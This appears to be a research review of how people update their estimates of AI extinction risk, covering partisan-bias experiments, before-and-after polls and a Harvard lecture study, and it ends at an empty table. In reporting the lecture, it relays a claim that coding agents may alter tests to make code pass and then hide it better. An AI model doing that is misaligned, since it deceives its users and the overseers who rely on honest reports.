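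In both experiments, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up closer to the Bayesian answer. The association was small (rank correlations of about −0.2 between test score and average error, and weaker on a second measure of error). High scorers responded slightly more than low scorers to signals that favoured their party, mostly because low scorers in the first experiment moved too far on unwelcome signals and not far enough on welcome ones. When the researchers repeated the first experiment with the signals hidden, the association between test score and error disappeared, so it wasn't just that low scorers give more erratic answers.

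The same experiments showed little partisan bias of any kind, which seems to conflict with Thaler's result. This may be because a bias as small as the one he measured is hard to detect when people also make bigger, unmotivated errors. In the second experiment, for example, people changed their beliefs much less than their own judgements of the signals required. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand also suggest that sophistication may increase bias only on entrenched disputes such as gun control, which their partisan statements did not cover. Extinction from AI is not yet such a dispute for most people, so their result is probably the better guide. It is at least a reason not to assume that clever people with very different p(doom) estimates are using their intelligence to defend a side.

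### Ballot measures and arguing a side

Little and Nunnari used the order test because it works with real political information, for which nobody knows the correct update. They chose recent state ballot measures that had supporters and opponents in both parties, such as Colorado's Proposition 131, a 2024 proposal to let voters rank candidates for several state offices. This let them truthfully show some participants two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, and show others the reverse.

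The participants were 1,500 Democrats and Republicans, who each considered six measures. For each measure, they read a short factual description and said how likely they would be to vote for it. They then saw, in random order, the politicians' positions and a short passage arguing for or against the measure, and again said how likely they would be to vote for it.

People finished about 12 percentage points more favourable to a measure when their own party's politicians supported it than when the other party's did. Reading a passage in favour instead of one against made a difference of only 5.5 points. People also rated passages about 10 points higher, out of 100, when they already agreed with them. A voter who thinks her party usually supports sensible policies has good reason to care what it endorses, so these results may not all reflect partisan bias.

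If party loyalty had distorted how people read the passage, the endorsements should have had a bigger effect when they came before the passage. Their effect was instead 0.8 points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of much more than 1 point. There was also no order effect among strong partisans, or when the researchers paid people to predict how many members of their own party would support the measure. Participants were no better at remembering passages that suited their party's position.

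The test would miss conformity. Suppose a man supports whatever his party supports because he wants to belong. The endorsement moves him by 12 points whether he sees it first or last, and he reads the passage fairly in both cases, so he shows no order effect. The experiment is evidence that party loyalty did not distort people's reading of the arguments, but it can't show how much of the 12 points came from trust and how much from conformity. The measures were also fairly neutral, whereas Thaler picked topics on which each party had an obvious preferred answer, which may be why he found a bias.

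In their second experiment, Little and Nunnari left out the parties. They randomly assigned another 1,500 participants to argue for or against each of three measures. Some participants learned their side before reading four short pieces of information, and the rest learned it afterwards. Everyone then wrote an argument on each measure, knowing that one of their three arguments would compete with another participant's for a bonus.

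| When people learned their side | Gap in final support between those arguing for and those arguing against |
|---|---|
| After reading the information | about 7 points |
| Before reading the information | nearly 12 points |

The order effect is 4.7 points, with a standard error of 1.3. For comparison, people who saw only favourable information ended up about 10 points more supportive than people who saw only unfavourable information. So when people knew their side in advance, a random assignment affected their opinions about as much as everything they read.

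The first 7 points are harder to interpret. People who have to argue for a measure in writing may think of good points that are new to them, and it is reasonable for them to learn from them. They may also be reluctant to contradict what they have just written, or may guess what the researchers hope to see. But everyone wrote an argument, and the groups differed in whether they learned their side before or after reading.

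Participants also gave their opinion after each piece of information, which shows when the groups separated. Between the first piece and the fourth, people who knew they would argue for the measure became about 2 points more favourable relative to people who knew they would argue against it. This accounts for roughly half of the order effect. The rest seems to arise because people who learned their side early moved towards it twice, once when they heard it and again when they wrote, while the others made both moves at almost the same time. Only the first of these effects is biased reading in the strict sense, and Little and Nunnari found it in an analysis they had not specified in advance. In their planned memory test, people were slightly more likely to remember useful information if they had known it would be useful, but the difference could have been due to chance.

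Participants may have read selectively because they wanted to write a persuasive argument, not because they wanted the measure to be good or bad. Their opinions then followed the material they had collected. An ideal reasoner would correct for this selective reading, but these participants apparently corrected too little or not at all.

The contrast between the experiments is the main reason to worry more about advocates than about ordinary voters. A voter is mostly like the participants in the first experiment. She hears which party supports a measure, reads something about it and never has to defend her view in public. A campaigner is like the participants in the second experiment who knew their side in advance, except that he has known his for years and writes arguments every week. The order effect also varied little with party, strength of party attachment or prior opinion, so it seems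 to depend more on what people are doing than on their politics. A voter who spends her evenings arguing online may be as exposed to it as a professional campaigner.

Little and Nunnari present this as a conjecture, and they didn't test any politicians or activists. Professionals usually choose their side, often because they already believed in it, and they know far more than someone who has read four short items. They may also have practice in reading the other side's reports, since they have to answer them. On the other hand, they have much more at stake than a small bonus. The order effect is better supported, because earlier experiments, including one by Babcock and colleagues on bargaining, found the same pattern.

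The ballot measures resemble AI risk in that most people had no settled opinion of them and neither party was closely associated with them. The main outcome was less similar, because whether to vote for something depends partly on values, while the extinction claim is about what will happen. When Little and Nunnari paid people to predict how many others would support a measure, which is a factual question, the effects were about half as large, though still clear. Those smaller effects may be the better guide to how large the effects on p(doom) would be.

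### When party cues matter

A party cue is information about which party or party leader supports a position, and its influence varies widely by issue. Researchers writing for LSE (2019) found that cues mattered less when a policy's ideological meaning was obvious. For example, Democrats would follow their party to either side of the debate over whether to rely on sales taxes or income taxes, until they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on people with low incomes.

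That could be because the information helped or because it made people think harder. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, separated these effects in two large experiments. Information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting people to think harder about the policy did not. The NOMIS Foundation, one of the research's funders, notes in its summary, *Policy over party*, that some people may use the details of a policy to judge it on its merits, while others may use them to work out what their group would think.

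Effort alone did little, which is not surprising. If a voter knows only that her party supports a policy, thinking hard may just confirm that her party is the best guide she has. Asking people to reflect carefully on AI risk may likewise leave their reliance on party cues intact. Information should help more, but only if people can interpret it. A voter can learn which companies an AI licensing bill would cover and what it would cost them. No comparable facts would let her determine whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%, so a party's position could well have more influence on her estimate than on her view of the bill.

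People also follow party cues less when they suspect the party's motives. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found in three survey experiments that people followed their party less when they read that lobbyists and campaign donors had influenced its position. AI companies and their executives have become substantial political donors, so voters may hear that such influence shaped either party's AI policy.

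### A chatbot described as biased

People can also be suspicious of a machine. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic question with ChatGPT. Each person held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and the chatbot tried to talk them out of it over three rounds. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

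Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who abandoned the view altogether fell from 34% to 22%. A warning that mentioned bias without saying which party it favoured reduced persuasion less.

DiGiuseppe and Robison think motivated reasoning fits the transcripts best. People who had seen the strongest warning were no more dismissive, but they wrote more and argued more. But a Bayesian would also be less persuaded by a source she had reason to think was slanted, and she might well question it more closely. Some other results fit a Bayesian better than a loyal partisan. The warning had no greater effect on strong partisans or on people who especially distrusted the other party. It also worked whether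 or not the participant's own party tends to hold the mistaken view, although someone defending her party should resist most when its position is attacked.

The result suggests how the chatbot experiment and the ballot experiments could be connected. If describing a source as partisan makes people argue with it, doing so may put them in the state of mind in which Little and Nunnari found biased reading. Nobody has tested this connection directly. For AI risk, the more practical finding may be that even after the strongest warning, people on average changed their minds by most of the usual amount.

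### Nanotechnology before anyone had a side

An experiment on nanotechnology from December 2006 is the closest parallel to AI risk, in that it concerned a new technology on which the public had not yet divided. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, surveyed 1,862 Americans, more than 80% of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. About 1,500 read only a brief neutral description. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs, one on possible benefits such as stain-resistant clothing and better treatments for disease, and one on possible harm to health, the environment and privacy. The journal version appeared as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

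Kahan and his colleagues sorted people by their values in two ways. The first separated individualists, who want people left free to look after themselves, from communitarians, who give more weight to collective needs. The second separated hierarchs, who are comfortable with authority and traditional roles, from egalitarians, who are not. The researchers expected individualists and hierarchs to play down the risks of a new industry, and communitarians and egalitarians to take them more seriously. Participants rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, with higher scores for greater benefits relative to risks.

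| Group | Brief description only | Balanced information as well |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |

The information moved the groups apart, but the overall average showed no effect. In *Fixing the Communications Failures*, Kahan (2010) cited the experiment to support the general claim that groups with opposing values often become more polarised when they receive sound scientific information.

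These numbers give only limited support for that conclusion. The shift between individualists and communitarians was about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a predicted result to reach significance, yet the split between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Democrats and Republicans did not diverge significantly, though liberals and conservatives did.

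*Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) describes a second study, which the same team ran in the summer of 2007. Half of about 800 people read opposing arguments on whether to suspend the development of nanotechnology. The main result held only in part. Individualists and communitarians again moved apart, but hierarchs and egalitarians did not do so significantly, and the gap between liberals and conservatives did not widen.

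The follow-up also makes a Bayesian explanation more plausible. Among people who had read the arguments, existing worry about global warming and nuclear power strongly predicted worry about nanotechnology. Once the researchers adjusted for that and other characteristics, cultural values no longer predicted much. A woman who thinks the nuclear industry concealed its dangers can reasonably expect the same of the next industry, and may be alarmed to read that research on the risks is inconclusive. On Kahan's theory, her values explain why she worried about nuclear power, so adjusting for that worry would hide their influence. The study can't show which explanation is right.

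Another 800 people read the same arguments beside photographs of fictional policy experts, whose book titles made their values obvious. When an egalitarian expert wanted to suspend development and a hierarchical one wanted to continue, egalitarian and hierarchical readers moved further apart. When the experts swapped positions, the two groups of readers did too. When each kind of expert was equally likely to appear on either side, the gap nearly disappeared. People may have been following their group or just trusting experts who seemed to share their priorities, but in both cases who made an argument influenced them more than its content.

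This last result probably applies to AI better than the first. The nanotechnology paragraphs described familiar hazards, such as pollution and surveillance, to which people already had a political response. Extinction is harder to place politically. An individualist might dislike the regulation that AI risk seems to call for, but dislike the idea of machines taking control from people even more. Weighing benefits against harms is also different from estimating the chance of extinction. Someone can believe that the benefits of AI will probably outweigh its harms and still give extinction a 5% chance, so people who polarise over one question need not polarise over the other.

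The nanotechnology data also give a reason for caution about using familiarity to measure who has a stake. Among people who read only the brief description, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought that its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage, which knowledge of nanotechnology would not explain. They were more often male, educated and individualistic, and Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people of this kind both seek out new technology and worry less in general. If a survey finds that people who know AI well view it differently from people who don't, the difference may likewise come from the kinds of people in each group rather than from what they know.

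## Before-and-after tests of AI risk arguments on the public

The most direct way to find out how people respond to the case for AI extinction risk is to ask for their p(doom) before and after giving them an argument, an article or a lecture. This test is easy to run, but as with Maria and Tom, it can't by itself separate the effect of evidence from that of motive. It can still show how far the arguments move people and who moves most, and some explanations fit those patterns better than others.

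### Ten arguments and a paragraph about music

In 2024 AI Impacts tested ten arguments on about 570 Americans in four polls, the largest with 500 participants. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the project as a casual exercise without careful error checking. Participants first said how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. Each then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and answered the first question again.

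Each argument was only a few sentences long. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives the full set. One of them, the "second species" argument, is that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, and that AI will in effect be a species that does both better than humans, so it will come to dominate humans.

In the main poll of 500 participants, about 100 (20%) raised their estimate of p(doom), about 75 (15%) lowered it, and the other 65% gave the same answer as before. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from a starting mean of 24%. If the arguments had no effect, and people who changed their answer were equally likely to go either way, a gap that large would turn up about one time in fifteen. So the poll is fairly weak evidence that the arguments raised p(doom).

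The counterarguments had the clearest effect. In the first, much smaller poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about one time in eighty. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. The counterarguments were not especially strong. For example, one reply to the second species argument was that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them.

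Many of the people who lowered their estimates of the risk had said that they found the argument fairly compelling. A Bayesian could do this if she already knew roughly why people worry about AI but had never heard the objections, because only the objections would be new to her. But the objections could also have given people who disliked the conclusion a respectable reason to reject it, which is how motivated reasoning works in Kunda's account. A reader commenting on the results suggested adding a response after each objection, which would help show whether people react to an objection's content or just to its presence.

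The eleventh "argument" was a control. AI Impacts introduced it in the same words as the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it only made the case that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third-lowest for raising p(doom) but third-highest for being compelling. Participants may have meant only that the claim about music persuaded them. Either way, a high rating is weak evidence that someone has become more worried. One participant, for example, rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their p(doom) from 26% to zero.

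The arguments that raised p(doom) the most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand. They included the arguments that AI could speed up the invention of dangerous technologies and that people who gain much more power may choose futures others would consider catastrophic. Arguments about AI systems as rivals to humanity came next. However, only about 45 people read each argument, so another poll could easily rank them differently.

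How people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Button users gave lower estimates before reading anything. AI Impacts suspects that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

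If the form of the question can change an answer that much, many participants probably had no settled p(doom) to report. Earlier work by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also suggests this. Its American respondents most often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 1%, but the median was around 15%. Large stated probabilities also don't seem to affect people's priorities much. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

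Someone who makes up a number on the spot may make up a different one five minutes later. Noise like this increases the share of people who appear to change their minds, and could account for much of the movement in both directions in the AI Impacts polls. The noise should mostly cancel out in the average, though.

### Why expert opinion lowered people's estimates

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising p(doom). This surprised AI Impacts, because people so often cite experts to justify worrying about AI. The argument was that the people best placed to judge, such as AI researchers and forecasters, often give extinction or similar disempowerment a substantial probability. According to a comment on the results, the poll's version used 5% as an example of such a probability.

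But the experts' figure of 5% was lower than most participants' own estimates, which had a median of 11%. Someone who starts at 24% and gives the experts' figure the same weight as their own, averaging the two in log-odds, should end at about 11%. Someone who starts at 1% should end at about 2% by the same method. Since more participants started above 5% than below it, more should lower their estimates than raise them. On this reading, participants took the experts seriously, and the argument came last only because AI Impacts ranked arguments by how far they raised p(doom).

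A strict Bayesian would also consider what she had expected the experts to say. If her estimate was 11% even though she assumed that experts dismissed the idea, learning that they say 5% should make her more worried. AI Impacts did not ask what people had expected. The commenter suggests that people first state a higher p(doom) than they really believe and then drift towards whatever number they see next. Researchers could check this by telling some participants that 5% is the experts' figure and others that a computer picked it at random. If both groups lowered their estimates by the same amount, that would show that attributing the figure to experts made no difference.

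People who know the subject well also ranked expert opinion as the least compelling argument when AI Impacts posted *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a constant topic. One reader objected that AI experts had a poor record and that their forecasts shifted by decades with small changes in wording. Another pointed out that whatever had persuaded the experts would be a better argument than the fact that it had persuaded them. For a reader who already knows those arguments, hearing that other people accept them does add little.

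Wilson got nearly the opposite result in *Effective AI Outreach* with a different way of asking. He had 100 people, 20 of them his friends and family, each read one of four short texts, then asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic AI risks. Overall, 79% said they were more concerned. Among those who read the text about experts' views, 80% said so and nobody said they were less concerned. Wilson did not measure their concern beforehand, and three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned" while only one was "less".

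Still, the two results may be compatible. Someone who lowers her p(doom) from 24% to 11% after hearing from experts could honestly say she is more concerned. Her 24% may have been an idle guess, and she now knows that informed people take the danger seriously.

### News articles and videos in 2022 and 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that tries to make the public aware of existential risks, had used the same before-and-after design earlier. Its *Paper Summary* describes showing news articles or videos about AI risk to 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, in ten surveys of 50 people each. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

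That was in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, and the average estimate rose for every item, by between 4 and 11 points. Before seeing anything, participants listed three events that could wipe out humanity in the next hundred years. About 7% had mentioned AI in the first round, and about 12% did in the second. So these studies tested the argument when it was new to nearly everyone, and the same articles might well have less effect on an audience today.

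The Observatory also reported that, on average, 40% of participants in the first round showed higher awareness, meaning that they moved AI up their list of threats or added it. This measure counts only upward moves, because people who moved AI down were grouped with people who made no change. If the main AI Impacts poll were scored this way, its arguments would have "worked" on 20% of people, and the 15% who moved down would not be counted separately. The average probabilities are safer to use because they include everyone.

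The group concluded that items from more trusted outlets had more effect, but the evidence for this is mixed. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* produced the largest rise, 11 points, but another *Time* article produced one of the smallest, about 4. A Fox News video had about as much effect as one from *The Economist*, which participants trusted much more. With 50 people per item, these comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of outlets.

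The samples could not show much about differences between parties either. The Observatory recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. A commenter on the first study warned that Prolific's users are unusually educated and liberal, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. If Republicans had responded differently, an average over these samples would mostly have hidden the difference.

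### A lecture at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a study from March of that year, is more useful for the question of who updates, because it compared newcomers with people who already knew the arguments. It reports how the audience's answers changed at a Harvard event where Kestin and Soares were both on stage. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superhuman AI for many years, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

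According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), Soares told the audience that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and so don't know what is going on inside. Training rewards a system for something measurable, such as a user's approval, which only roughly matches what people want. He compared this with birth control, which lets humans satisfy a drive that evolved for reproduction without reproducing. He said a coding agent told to fix a program may alter the tests instead, and after apologising may do it again and hide it better. Kestin raised objections, including that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI.

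Of about 180 people in the hall, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges to estimate how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Using the middle of each range, Kestin and Soares calculated that the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. One attendee had heard nothing about the subject before, and the rest divided as follows.

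| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The "experts" here are people who said they had expert-level exposure to the arguments, which is different from being an AI researcher. Only two of the ten moved, both downwards. If experts responded like the people who had heard "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would move up. The reversal may therefore be due to chance, as Kestin and Soares more or less acknowledge. The difference between newcomers and everyone else is better supported, because the shifts shrink steadily across the whole audience as exposure increases.

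However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior exposure only after the lecture. People who found it eye-opening may have decided that they had known little before, while those who were unmoved may have decided that they had heard it all already. That could produce part of the pattern even if both groups had known the same amount beforehand. Asking everyone before the lecture would have avoided this problem.

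The audience was also unusual. Its median starting estimate of 50% was ten times the median among AI researchers who answered a very similar question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). The assumption that companies proceed unimpeded probably raised the Harvard figure, and the answer options may have too, since only two of the seven ranges lay below 20%. But attendees had also chosen to come to a lecture about a book with that title. Before the lecture, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

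People who choose to attend a lecture can differ from others in how they respond to it, as well as in their starting views. *How Does Treatment Self-Selection Affect Inferences About Political Communication?* found that people who would choose different political messages also react to them differently. A lecture that persuades people who wanted to hear it may therefore have no effect on those who chose not to attend. The Harvard figures also leave out 40 people who answered the first survey but not the second. If unimpressed people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the reported average rise is too high.

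### From average shifts to likelihood ratios

Dividing the odds after an argument by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio that would have produced the change. For the AI Impacts poll,

$$\frac{0.253/0.747}{0.24/0.76}\approx 1.07.$$

| Study | Average before | Average after | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, main poll | 24% | 25.3% | 1.07 |
| Existential Risk Observatory, first round | 13.5% | 20.3% | 1.6 |
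| Kestin and Soares | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.3 |

The average reader of an AI Impacts argument responded as if the argument were only 7% more likely to exist in a world where AI will destroy or disempower humanity than in one where it won't. For the Harvard lecture, the figure is about 30%. These small numbers don't seem absurd, because people will write arguments for AI doom and give lectures about it whether or not the danger is real.

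Kestin and Soares also report likelihood ratios, some of them very large, but these concern whether people's answers shifted, not whether AI will cause extinction. Among attendees who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their answers and none lowered them. The probability that nine coins all land heads is 1 in 512, so Kestin and Soares report a ratio of 512 to 1 in favour of a real upward shift. That is strong evidence that the lecture, or something else about the evening, changed people's answers.

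A reasonable-looking average doesn't show that individuals updated correctly, partly because nobody knows the correct ratio. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If the correct ratio for a few sentences about a second species is 1.01, then even an average as small as 1.07 is an overreaction.

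An average can also hide people moving in opposite directions. Suppose everyone starts at 24%, then half of them like the conclusion and double their odds, while the other half dislike it and halve theirs. The two groups end at about 39% and 14%, and the overall average is about 26%. A researcher who looked only at that average would see a mild, sensible response to a weak argument, although everyone had distorted it. In the real poll most people didn't move, so opposite shifts can't have been this widespread, but the average alone wouldn't have shown this.

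Converting an average into a ratio also gives the wrong answer when people start with different estimates. If one person at 2% and another at 46% both apply a ratio of 1.5, they reach about 3% and 56%. Their average rises from 24% to 29.5%, which implies a ratio of only 1.33. Individual ratios would be better, but the published results give only averages. Individual ratios from the Harvard survey would also be very rough, because it used ranges as wide as 20 points.

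Nearly everyone in an audience can become more worried without violating the rule that a Bayesian's expected change is zero. Everyone at Harvard heard the same lecture. If it was better than they had expected, all of them could correctly raise their estimates, just as everyone who sees the same surprising election result moves in the same direction. The 29 people who moved up are therefore closer to one observation than to 29. Testing the rule would require following people through many lectures and articles, some of which should turn out worse than expected and lower their estimates.

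Augenblick and Rabin worked out a fuller version of such a test. As Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, explain, a Bayesian who changes her beliefs must on average become correspondingly more certain. If $p_0$ is her probability before some evidence and $p_1$ her probability after it, then

$$E\big[(p_1-p_0)^2\big]=p_0(1-p_0)-E\big[p_1(1-p_1)\big].$$

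The left side measures how far she expects to move, and the right side how much uncertainty she expects to lose. Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, so if she goes from 13.5% to 20.3%, the average change in the Observatory's first round, her uncertainty rises from 0.117 to 0.162. This can happen to a Bayesian on one occasion. But if her estimate kept moving up and down with each article and never settled near 0 or 1, she would be changing her mind more than the evidence justified.

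Kestin and Soares also report that attendees became more confident in their own answers, and that this increase tended to be larger for people whose p(doom) went up. They take this as a sign that the changes were genuine belief updates. The pattern is slight evidence against people having ticked a higher box at random. But being more confident that 70% is the right figure is different from being closer to certain of extinction, and a person who had reasoned her way to a conclusion she wanted would also feel surer of it.

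### Why newcomers moved more

One explanation for the Harvard pattern is that newcomers have no stake and can take a good argument at face value, while people who know the subject have often taken a side and resist changing their minds. A rival explanation is that the informed attendees had already heard most of what Soares said, or something close to it, and had already changed their estimates. If so, a Bayesian in their position would change them little on hearing the same arguments again.

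The second explanation accounts more easily for the people whose answers didn't change. If informed attendees had been protecting a position, the worried ones should have favored the lecture and the doubters Kestin's objections, and many would have moved in opposite directions. Instead, three-quarters of those who had heard a great deal gave the same answer as before. Starting estimates didn't significantly predict who shifted, although 43% of the audience started with estimates below 40% and might have been expected to resist. But stubborn people who ignored everything would also have given the same answer, and wide answer ranges hide small changes.

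Other parts of the data don't fit well with the idea that informed people had already taken the arguments into account. Attendees started with similar estimates regardless of how much they had heard, but if these arguments raise p(doom), those who had heard them before should have arrived more worried than newcomers. The newcomers also finished with higher estimates. If everyone began near 50%, people who had heard a little finished at about 62% and people who had heard a great deal at about 53%. If the newcomers had only been catching up, they should have stopped at about 53% too.

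The informed people may also have already taken the objections into account. Someone who has followed the debate for several years will have come across both Soares's arguments and the objections to them, and the two may have roughly cancelled out. A newcomer heard both within an hour, with an experienced advocate there to answer the objections. In the AI Impacts polls, a short list of objections turned a small average rise into a fall, which suggests that newcomers may be sensitive to that balance.

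A more evenly matched event gives this some support. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark at the start. The other side had gained 4 points by the end, according to the blog Global Nerdy. Few people changed their minds, although 92% had said they could, as a comment on the first post points out. The voting system failed on the night and some people may not have voted again by email, so even the direction of the change is uncertain.

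Self-selection could explain why newcomers and informed people started out equally worried. A person who knows almost nothing about AI risk but attends a talk on why AI will kill everyone is probably more worried than most people who know as little, while a well-informed person might go to argue, meet the speaker or get a book signed. Among people who haven't chosen to attend such a talk, knowledge and worry may go together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The more familiar experts may have become worried by learning the arguments, or they may have studied the subject because they were already worried.

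Either explanation could account for the two experts who moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the point about language models learning from human writing. If so, informed people still change their views when they hear something new to them, or something put better than before. But this interpretation rests on two people's answers, and a critic could equally say that they had a reason to want the danger to be smaller.

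Neither Kestin and Soares nor the other researchers measured what people stood to lose by changing their minds. Attendees reported whether they were students, academics or retired, but not whether they worked on AI or had taken a public position on it. To separate the explanations, a researcher would need to test well-read people with nothing to lose and newcomers with a stake. The well-read group's views should hardly change if familiarity with the arguments explains the pattern, and the newcomers' views should hardly change if stakes explain it. It would also help to ask people beforehand which of the arguments they had heard. Committed forecasters hardly changed their views in much longer debates, so the pattern isn't limited to one lecture, but they too had both knowledge and positions to defend.

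For now, prior knowledge is the better default explanation, because it must have had some effect. Stakes may have added to that effect, but the Harvard results can be explained without them.

### Pressure to please and missing comparisons

Some of the shift in answers may not reflect a change in belief, because after an hour of hearing that AI will probably kill everyone, people can guess which answer the organisers hope for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and kept the polling anonymous to reduce the pressure to give that answer. Wilson's and the Observatory's participants could also guess which answer was hoped for.

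Research on other subjects suggests that this kind of pressure is usually weak. *Demand effects in survey experiments* (2019) found that people did not reliably give the answers researchers expected, even when paid to. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants in 11 standard tasks thought the researchers wanted, and estimated bounds on the resulting bias that averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

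An effect of 0.13 standard deviations is small, but so are some of the effects in question. If answers about p(doom) have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible given how much they vary, it amounts to about 3 points. This is more than twice the average rise in the AI Impacts poll, about half the rise at Harvard, and much less than the 12 points by which newcomers moved. The pressure at Harvard could have been greater than in those experiments, because people were sitting in a hall a few metres from the speaker rather than filling in an online form for strangers.

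A comparison group would remove most of this uncertainty. If half the audience had heard an equally gripping lecture on some other danger and answered the same questions twice, the change in their answers would show how much of the shift came from noise, from thinking about the question again and from the mood of the evening. In the AI Impacts poll, the people who read the music paragraph served as a comparison group, though there were only a few dozen of them. The Observatory had no such group, and neither did Wilson, who gave everyone one of four texts at random and so had no group that read none. Later randomised trials of AI risk messages included proper comparison groups.

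None of these studies followed up with participants later. The Observatory noted that in earlier research about half of such effects had lasted. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* collects examples that vary a good deal. In one, a message about special interests raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect was 0.41 points ten days later. In another, watching rude political arguments affected trust in politics, but the effect was undetectable after about a month.

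If people's p(doom) fell back a few weeks after the lecture, the lecture might have frightened them more than it informed them. They might also have forgotten the arguments, or read a good reply, in which case lowering their p(doom) would be proper Bayesian updating. A follow-up survey would therefore have to ask what people remembered and what they had read since, as well as their new p(doom).

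## Randomised experiments on AI risk messages and their sources

Randomised experiments provide the comparison group that Kestin and Soares lacked at Harvard. Participants are assigned messages at random, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including things the researchers did not measure. If average p(doom) rises by 6 points among people who hear about AI and by 3 among people who hear about another danger, the AI message accounts for about 3 points.

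Randomly assigning messages shows what a message caused, but not whether it worked through evidence or motive. To learn about motives, researchers have to randomise something that affects them, most obviously the speaker.

### Five headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice.

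Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" was the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the effects of the catastrophe headlines, with p-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

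| Rating | Scale | Study | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
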